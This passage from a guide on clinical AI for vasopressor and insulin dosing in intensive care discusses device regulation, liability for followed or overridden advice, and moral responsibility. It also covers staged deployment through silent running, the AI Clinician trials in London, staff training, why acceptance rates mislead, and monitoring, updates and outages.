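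A company could try to meet the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning or a training slide. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a clear instruction didn't prevent missed treatments, suggests that this would achieve little. The company would have better evidence if it tested clinicians with some wrong advice and measured how much of it they followed.

The device rules are changing too. Medtech Insight's *AI Act Is Officially Published* links to coverage of simultaneous revisions of the EU's AI, data and device laws, and raises the question of whether they will bring alignment or chaos. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the device regulation, including how it classifies software. Until such changes become law, vendors must classify their products under the current Rule 11. A hospital signing a contract that runs past 2028 should settle who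 will pay for any new assessment.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces separate device regulations in Great Britain. The vasopressor tablet would be a medical device there too, since its purpose is to guide an individual patient's treatment. But the British regulations grew out of older EU directives that had no equivalent of Rule 11, so the same program may be in a lower class than in the EU. The agency has planned to tighten the classes for software. A British hospital should therefore ask for the product's current class in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

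### Good or bad advice, followed or overridden

Permission to sell the software doesn't determine who is liable if a patient is harmed. Negligence law differs between countries, but a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that this caused the harm. Neither a bad outcome nor a departure from the software's advice is enough on its own.

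For this purpose, advice is good if the recommended dose suits the patient given the facts available at the time, and bad otherwise.

| | Doctor followed it | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | Little risk, even if the patient dies, because the dose was reasonable | Some risk if her own dose was unreasonable, but causation is hard to prove |
| **Bad advice** | Depends on whether a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Little risk if her own dose was reasonable |

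The hardest of these cases is bad advice that the doctor followed. If the tablet displayed 3.0 mcg/kg/min and she set the pump to that dose, the recommendation would be a poor defence, because any intensive care doctor should recognise the dose as extreme. If a hidden fault in the program made it display 0.30, and many competent doctors would choose that dose, she has probably not been negligent. The patient's claim would then be against the company, or against the hospital if it had set the software up badly. Errors that a quick check would have caught fall between these two cases, such as a weight of 170 kg on the screen for a patient who obviously weighs much less.

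Overriding good advice becomes riskier for the doctor as the evidence for the software improves. No trial has shown that software trained to recommend vasopressor doses helps patients, so a competent doctor can reasonably prefer her own dose. If several large trials showed fewer deaths and most hospitals adopted the software, a doctor who ignored it without a reason could fall below the professional standard. Insulin software is closer to having that level of support, although better glucose control has not led to better survival.

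This gives a cautious doctor a reason to stay with the customary dose. If she follows unusual advice and the patient dies, she has to defend the dose, but few people will question her if she ignores the advice and the patient dies on the usual one. Learned software can be useful only where it departs from common practice, so fear of liability could cancel the benefit of a better program. At present, though, the same caution protects patients from programs whose unusual advice nobody has tested.

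Many decisions don't fit any of the four cells. If the doctor compromised on 0.25, a court would have to ask whether that dose was reasonable. Compromising is not a defence in itself. It would help her more to have written a short note saying that she chose a step she could reverse and would look again in 15 minutes.

The software's log may become evidence, and it can mislead. In the worked example based on the Imperial simulation, most of the refused advice was safe. After a death, an "override" entry looks like a warning that the doctor ignored. Nobody brings to court the similar entries for patients who recovered after an override.

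### Proving that the dose caused the death

Even a clearly unreasonable dose doesn't lead to compensation unless it caused harm. Many courts ask whether this is more likely than not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of patients like this one die on 0.20 and 20% die on 0.30, and that no patient does worse on the higher dose. Out of 100 patients on 0.20, 30 die, and ten of those would have lived on 0.30. For a patient who died on 0.20, the chance that the lower dose made the difference is:

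(30 − 20) / 30 = 33%

The claim would fail on these figures, although the better dose would have saved one patient in ten. The probability that the dose caused the death exceeds 50% only if the death rate on the dose given is more than double the rate on the alternative. Some courts, but not all, compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

The existing evidence falls far short of that. In the OVISS study, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the program's rule on vasopressin. Suppose 40% of patients die when their doctors depart from the rule. The finding is too fragile to take at face value, but if it were correct, about 35% of those patients would have died if their doctors had followed it, so the chance that the departure caused a particular death would be about 12%.

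Gross errors are much easier to prove. If the pump delivers ten times the intended dose and the patient's heart rhythm fails within minutes, the monitor will show the sequence. Insulin errors are similar, since a blood test can show dangerously low glucose soon after the dose.

Liability law is therefore likely to catch sudden, obvious harm but miss a program that makes slightly worse choices for thousands of patients. If a learned policy raised mortality from 20% to 22%, it would cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, but the chance that it had caused any particular death would be only 9%, so no single family could prove its case by the usual standard. Only a trial, or monitoring across many patients, could reveal the harm.

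### Claims against the hospital and the manufacturer

The doctor is often the easiest person to identify, but several others may have had a better opportunity to prevent the error.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The doctor accepted 0.30 although she had seen a dangerous heart rhythm | The doctor |
| A nurse typed 170 kg and the software accepted it without a query | The nurse, and the company that left out the check |
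| The tablet assumed the wrong syringe concentration | The company or the hospital, depending on who set up the connection |
| The developers trained the program on data with the events in the wrong order | The company |
| The hospital used the program for children although its makers intended it for adults | The hospital |

A patient who sues the company for negligence has to show that it was careless, which may require access to its code, training data and test results. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue and expressly treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

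The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court can presume that point unless the company rebuts it. A company can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for instance through an update it controls.

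Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. No one can expect a dosing program to be right every time, so a wrong recommendation is not automatically a defect. A program that recommends 3.0 because of a misplaced decimal point would very likely be defective, but one that recommends 0.30 where most experts would have chosen 0.20 might not be. Causation also remains hard to prove when the effect is small. The presumption can help a patient who can show that the defect probably caused the harm but can't explain how the program went wrong, so it is little help when the chance that the defect caused the harm is 9%.

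The directive doesn't change the standard for doctors, which each country's law still sets. Software that went on the market before the December date remains under the older rules. A hospital that buys early should ask whether the version on its tablets falls under the old rules or the new ones.

### Blame for a system that nobody at the bedside can inspect

A doctor may deserve moral blame for harm without being legally liable for it, and the reverse can also be true. Habli and colleagues leave the law aside and ask whether it is fair to hold a clinician morally accountable for harm that follows from a program's advice.

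They start from two conditions for moral responsibility that many philosophers accept and that go back to Aristotle. A person must have had control over the action, unless she lost it through her own recklessness. She must also have understood the action and its likely consequences well enough, unless her ignorance came from negligence. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition for the crash, but a driver who ignored a brake warning for a month can't be excused on the same grounds.

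The doctor who sets the pump to 0.30 meets both conditions for that act, because she chose the rate and knows what noradrenaline does. But Habli and colleagues argue that this final choice is only part of the decision. The program has already interpreted the data for her, and she can't direct how it does so or be sure that its conclusions reflect her clinical intentions. She may not be able to find out how it arrived at 0.30. Her workload and any habit of relying on the program also affect whether she accepts its advice.

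Habli and colleagues conclude that none of the people involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility. The developers can't specify everything the software should do in intensive care, and the safety engineers can't foresee every situation it will meet. Even so, Habli and colleagues want both groups included in any assessment of who is accountable, and they think the idea of moral responsibility needs updating.

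One reply is that doctors have always relied on things they can't inspect. A doctor who acts on a potassium result doesn't know how the laboratory's analyser works, and nobody thinks she is less responsible for her treatment. She needs to know how reliable the result is and when to doubt it. This reply works well for insulin software supported by trial results, but less well for a learned vasopressor policy. A laboratory can check its analyser against samples of known concentration, but nobody has a set of patients with known best doses for checking the policy.

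Another reply is that the doctor can always refuse the advice. Kempt and Nagel, cited earlier on second opinions, hold that she remains responsible for the final decision however accurate the machine is. But the freedom to refuse matters less when she has no time to check. The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because it considers a doctor in an emergency unlikely to be able to review the advice. A hospital can't consistently accept that view and then blame her for failing to review it.

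The rate at which doctors miss errors also affects who deserves the blame. At the rate in the Imperial simulation, doctors would miss about eight of every 50 unsafe recommendations. A company or hospital that has seen such figures can predict that doctors will miss some errors, though not which doctor will miss which one, and it accepts those misses when it puts the program into use. It is therefore unfair to treat each miss as a personal failing unless the doctor was unusually careless.

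When responsibility is spread across several parties, each may end up with a share too small to matter. The doctor may then tell a patient's family that she trusted the software, while the hospital says the regulator had cleared it and the company says the doctor made the final decision. To avoid this, each party needs a specific duty that others can check. The doctor answers for examining the patient and using what she knew. The hospital answers for training, staffing and the software's connection to hospital records, and the company answers for the software's data, tests and limits.

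The company's duties include writing a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Habli and colleagues want it to change as staff and software adapt to each other. A safety case might assume that doctors catch as many errors as they did in the simulation. If doctors become less wary, they miss more errors, even though nobody has changed the program. The company depends on the hospital to measure how many errors doctors miss, and the hospital can judge whether that number is too high only if the company has stated how many it assumed.

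As Habli and colleagues put it, if clinicians lack robust control and knowledge of a system's recommendations, a patient can reasonably want to know why the clinicians followed them. "The tablet recommended it" is not an adequate answer. Even without knowing how the program works, the doctor could explain that the patient's pressure was too low, that 0.30 was within the range she considered safe, that she had checked the reading and the weight, and that she planned to look again in 15 minutes.

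## Introducing the software on a ward and watching it

A hospital can start by running the software without showing its advice to anyone on the treating team, then widen access in stages, stopping if something goes wrong.

| Stage | Who sees the advice | What the hospital can learn | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody who is treating the patients | Whether the software works on local data | Data arrive late or not at all, or the software recommends dangerous doses |
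| Evaluators only | Experienced doctors who are not treating those patients | Whether the doses look acceptable | Evaluators often call the doses clearly wrong |
| Limited use with review | Trained staff at a few beds | How the advice changes treatment | Staff follow unsound advice, or reviewers can't keep up |
| Routine use | All trained staff | Whether the results last | A fault, a change in patients, or an update that fails its tests |

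*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on drugs for an irregular heartbeat, proposes a similar sequence but adds a randomised trial before routine use. A machine-learned vasopressor program needs that trial too. A hospital can move faster with a program already tested in trials, such as LOGIC-Insulin, and concentrate on data connections and training.

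### Silent running

Nagendran and colleagues note that the AI Clinician learned from patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A hospital that installs such a program today has different patients, equipment and prescribing habits. Running the program silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians, shows how it behaves there without affecting anyone's care.

The vendor should not change the program during this stage, or the results will mix different versions. The hospital can measure how often an input is missing, how long each recommendation takes to appear, and how often a patient is unlike those in the training data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends stress tests with abnormal inputs before the next stage. For a dosing program, the hospital could enter a weight of 170 kg for a 70 kg patient, or freeze the blood pressure reading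 for an hour, and check whether the program still recommends a dose.

Silent running can test a forecast more fully than a recommended dose. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a program that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares its predictions with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions over six months. A silent program that recommends vasopressor doses can't be checked this way, because nobody learns what would have happened on the dose it recommended.

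The hospital can still count dangerous recommendations, but it has to review a large number of recommendations to estimate how common they are. If reviewers find none among 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a 20-bed unit that gets 120 recommendations a day would see a dangerous one about every three days. The unit would collect 1,000 recommendations in just over a week, but from only a few dozen patients, so a silent run should last much longer.

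Staff running a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the software's advice, should decide beforehand when reviewers will alert the treating team. If a reviewer notices that a patient's recorded weight is wrong, the team needs to know immediately, even though telling them makes the test slightly less reliable.

The results of a silent run can change how a hospital sets up the software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team used its silent run to choose settings and prepare the safety case that the hospital needed. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier finding that no formal guidance exists for silent evaluation in healthcare. A hospital therefore has to set its own pass marks, and should do so before it sees the results.

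### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Imperial College London registered two studies to move the AI Clinician from silent operation to bedside use. The earlier one, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* (NCT05287477, or XP1), was planned for two NHS trusts.

In XP1, the software was to process patients' records without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Senior doctors who were not treating those patients would evaluate the advice. Each would enter the hourly fluid rate and vasopressor dose they recommended, see the software's doses, and then enter their own recommendations again. They would also rate the software's dose as "certainly too low", "possibly too low", "likely appropriate", "possibly too high" or "certainly too high".

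For the invented patient, an evaluator might enter 0.20 mcg/kg/min, see the software recommend 0.30, change her entry to 0.25 and rate the recommended dose "possibly too high". Her two entries show how far she moved, and her rating shows that she moved despite doubts. However, an evaluator who works from the record can't see mottled skin or sweating, so she and the software may miss the same signs.

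The team planned to report the share of recommendations in each category, and the median and interquartile range of the differences between the software's doses and the evaluators'. The categories are more useful, because if the software and the evaluators both chose no vasopressor in more than three-quarters of cases, the median and both ends of that range would be zero, however badly they disagreed about the rest. Separate results for patients already on vasopressors would avoid this.

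Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (NCT05748301) describes the next study, in which the software would run in real time on dedicated computers at the bedside. It would take place in three units at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Nurses would have to wait for later studies. After each recommendation, the doctor would answer three questions:

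- Does the dose appear appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you change your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if a machine were about to give this dose automatically?

The last question resembles the one Festor and colleagues asked in their simulation. XP2 could show how often doctors intervene with real patients, but the researchers would need a separate judgement of each dose to know whether the doctors were right. The study has no comparison group, and its stated aim is to test feasibility before a large randomised trial.

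Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study as of October 2026. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, but Syfrah (2023), a website that copies trial registrations, shows no update since that February and lists the study's status as unknown. The studies may have stalled or finished without a publication.

The registrations also leave it unclear whether XP1 was complete before XP2 was due to begin. In January 2023, the XP2 team wrote that XP1 had let them check the algorithm's safety. But XP1 was due to continue until August 2024, and according to Syfrah (2022), one of the two trusts had not started recruiting by October 2023. A hospital should ask for the results of each stage, because a registration shows only that the stage was planned.

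### DECIDE-AI and IMPACT

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers small early studies, such as XP2, in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system, how they prepared, which version they used, and whether it changed during the study. They should also report errors, how often users departed from the advice and why, and how easy the system was to use.

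The guideline helps readers find out more about a study, but it doesn't set requirements the software must meet, so a study could report every item and still show that the software is dangerous. Few researchers use such guidelines. Berkhout and colleagues found that only 16% of intensive care AI studies cited any reporting standard. The reviewers couldn't judge the risk of bias in 25% of the studies that cited one, compared with 43% of those that didn't. This difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to cite a standard.

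*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026), by Yeh, Shih and colleagues, covers software such as language models, so it would suit the planned ChatGPT-5 trial better than the AI Clinician. Specialists from several countries developed it by consensus and assessed whether its items cover what matters (content validity). Their agreement helps a hospital decide what to examine, but it isn't evidence that patients do better with a tool that scores well.

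### Training before limited use

Nurses and doctors need to know what the software is trying to achieve, which facts it uses, which it lacks, and when not to use it. Micocci and colleagues conclude that staff also need to learn how reinforcement learning works. A short explanation is probably enough, since a nurse can spot a stopped infusion without knowing how the program calculated its action values.

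One of the cases in those interviews would make a good training exercise. A 45-year-old woman weighing 146 kg had a mean arterial pressure of 99 mmHg seven hours into treatment, on a vasopressor dose of 0.20. The AI Clinician recommended cutting the vasopressor to 0.07 and nearly doubling her fluid, although she was producing almost no urine. One nurse partly agreed about the vasopressor but worried that the fluid would overload the patient. Another would have kept the vasopressor and cut the fluid. Trainees could work through the same disagreement and practise judging the vasopressor and fluid recommendations separately.

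Training should include some wrong recommendations that look plausible. The results are more informative about the whole unit than about one person. A doctor who misses one wrong recommendation in five still has about an even chance of catching all of them in a short test that contains three. Pooled results from 40 doctors would reveal the problem. Repeating the test each year would help detect a loss of skill.

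The unit could then start using the software for a few beds on weekday shifts, when a senior doctor is available. That doctor would review every large disagreement between staff and the software the same day, along with a random sample of the recommendations staff accepted. Any doctor on the unit should be able to pause the software, but restarting it should require agreement from the people responsible for its safety.

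### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsound.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted | 840 | 790 |
| Sound advice refused | 60 | 110 |
| Unsound advice accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Unsound advice refused | 40 | 90 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **90%** | **80%** |

Ward A looks better on a chart of acceptance rates. But if following an unsound recommendation costs ten times as much as refusing a sound one, the cost of each ward's errors is:

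Ward A: (60 × 10) + 60 = 660 units

Ward B: (10 × 10) + 110 = 210 units

The conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of ten. Ward B does better whenever following unsound advice costs more than refusing sound advice.

Wards with equal acceptance rates can also differ greatly in the harm that results. If staff on a hypothetical ward C accepted 80% of recommendations at random, their acceptance rate would match ward B's. But they would accept 80 unsound recommendations and refuse 180 sound ones, causing 980 units of harm.

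Reviewers have to sample the recommendations that staff accepted as well as the overrides, even though nobody has complained about the accepted ones. Many hospitals would investigate by reviewing the overrides, but this would miss the difference between wards A and B. Similar shares of overrides were justified, 40 of 100 (40%) in ward A and 90 of 200 (45%) in ward B. However, 6.7% of the advice that staff accepted in ward A was unsound, compared with 1.3% in ward B.

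A target for how often staff accept the software's recommendations would make matters worse. Staff can meet it most easily by questioning the advice less, and a vendor can help them by having the software recommend whatever dose the patient is already receiving.

### Judging soundness when nobody knows the correct dose

Reviewers can recognise some unsound recommendations without knowing the best dose. A recommendation is unsound if the software used the wrong weight or another patient's blood result, even if the dose looks reasonable. It is also unsound if it matches a hazard the hospital defined in advance, such as a maximum vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, unless there is a special reason for it in that patient's case.

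For the rest, a hospital can ask two or more experienced doctors to judge each case independently. They should see only what was known at the time. They should not know whether the patient survived, because a death makes a reasonable dose look worse, or which dose came from the software. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) describes a similar "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians judge treatment plans from software and from other clinicians without being told which is which. A hospital should give more weight to whether a plan is safe than to whether it passes for a human one, since doctors make mistakes too.

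How often reviewers agree depends on the cases. When Nagendran and colleagues piloted their six simulated patients on other doctors, 93% of ratings agreed with the safe and unsafe labels, which separated ordinary doses from extreme ones. Doctors would probably agree much less about doses of 0.20 and 0.30 for the invented patient, so reviewers need a third label, "can't tell". Accepting or refusing advice with that label should not count as an error.

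Even a small rate of mislabelling distorts the results, because most advice is sound. If reviewers mislabel 5% of cases in each direction, they will label as unsound about 99 of the recommendations ward A accepted and about 49 of those ward B accepted, when the true numbers are 60 and 10. Ward A still looks worse, but the gap shrinks from sixfold to twofold. Another reviewer should recheck every case labelled unsound.

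*AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can add some evidence by measuring a near-term outcome linked to the one that matters. For example, a unit could check whether blood pressure recovered within an hour when doctors happened to give roughly the dose that the software recommended. But this comparison has the same confounding as off-policy evaluation.

### What to log, and how to notice a change

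The log should include the doses, inputs and software version, and also what staff did afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists later actions and workload alongside edits, overrides and acceptance. If a nurse accepts a dose of 0.30 and cuts it to 0.20 ten minutes later because of a disturbed heart rhythm, the acceptance alone is misleading. The hospital also needs to record how many hours the software ran without anyone looking at it and how quickly staff dismiss its messages, since quick dismissal can be an early sign of alert fatigue.

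The silent run gives the unit a baseline for spotting later changes. Suppose 5% of recommendations during that run lacked a recent lactate result. At 840 recommendations a week, the unit should expect about 42 to lack one. If each recommendation were independent, a weekly count above about 61 would be very unusual. But one patient with no blood tests can account for many missing results, so the unit should base its limit on how much the weekly count varied during the silent run.

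| What changed | What the hospital might notice |
|---|---|
| The laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units | A normal result of 2 mmol/L appears as 18 |
| Some beds get new pressure sensors | Readings from those beds no longer match arm-cuff readings |
| The hospital opens a heart surgery unit | More patients are unlike those the software learned from |
| Doctors adopt a new guideline on vasopressin | Their plans move away from the advice at the same time |

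Averages for the whole unit can hide a serious fault. If one of 20 monitors reads 10 mmHg too low, the unit's average falls by only 0.5 mmHg, but that monitor's patient may get too much noradrenaline. The hospital should compare individual beds and devices, and check results separately for groups such as older patients or those on dialysis.

If doctors agree with the software more often over time, the program may suit the patients better, or the doctors may have started to copy it. Occasionally asking doctors to enter a plan before they see the advice would help to show which is happening.

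Somebody with the authority to act has to review all this regularly. A monthly meeting suits slow trends, but a dangerous recommendation needs a response the same day, including any report the law requires. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire these programs in practice, so hospitals have few tested examples to copy.

### Updates

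A new version can give different advice for the same patient, so staff's experience with the old version may no longer apply. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one. If the two differ noticeably in 42 of a week's 840 recommendations, reviewers can concentrate on those 42. They should also check a small sample of the rest, because both versions could make the same error. The hospital should also test the new version on its list of dangerous cases and on the faulty inputs from the original silent run.

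Retraining the software on the hospital's own recent records is risky because, once doctors have started following its advice, those records partly reflect that advice. If the software had recommended too much vasopressor, the records would show more patients on high doses, which could be mistaken in retraining for the doctors' own preference. The log of what doctors planned before they saw the advice helps separate their judgement from the software's influence.

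Other changes can have the same effect as a software update. A new electronic record system may rename a field or change how often it stores blood pressure, even though the vendor hasn't changed the dosing program. If the software uses a language model that runs on an outside company's computers, that company may change the model without the hospital installing anything. The contract should fix the version and require notice before the company withdraws it.

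After an update, the hospital should keep the old version ready so that it can go back quickly if the new one causes problems. If the update fixed a dangerous fault, switching the software off is safer than going back. Staff need to know the date of the update and what changed, and the log should keep results from before and after it separate.

### When the system is down

Software that is available 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month. During an outage, the pump keeps running at its last rate, but staff have to choose the next dose themselves. Each bed needs the unit's ordinary dosing protocol on paper, including how to calculate a pump rate from the patient's weight and the concentration in the syringe. Practising without the tablet for part of a shift every few months would show whether staff can still set doses this way.

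A partial failure, such as the loss of blood pressure readings alone, is harder to notice than a blank screen. The safest rule is for staff to ignore all recommendations, including the last one they saw before the fault, once an essential input is out of date.

Staff also need a way to report faults that doesn't depend on the software. In XP2, the researchers planned an online form separate from the AI Clinician, so that doctors could still report a server failure. But the form was to be on the same laptop, so a doctor whose laptop had frozen would have needed to report it by telephone or on paper.

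When the connection returns after an outage, someone should enter the missing doses and readings and check the patient's current pump rate before the software gives its next recommendation. Suppose the tablet fails at 2 p.m. while the invented patient is on 0.20, and a nurse raises the dose to 0.25 and then 0.30 before the tablet comes back at 4 p.m. If nobody has entered those changes, the program will calculate as though her pressure had recovered on 0.20.
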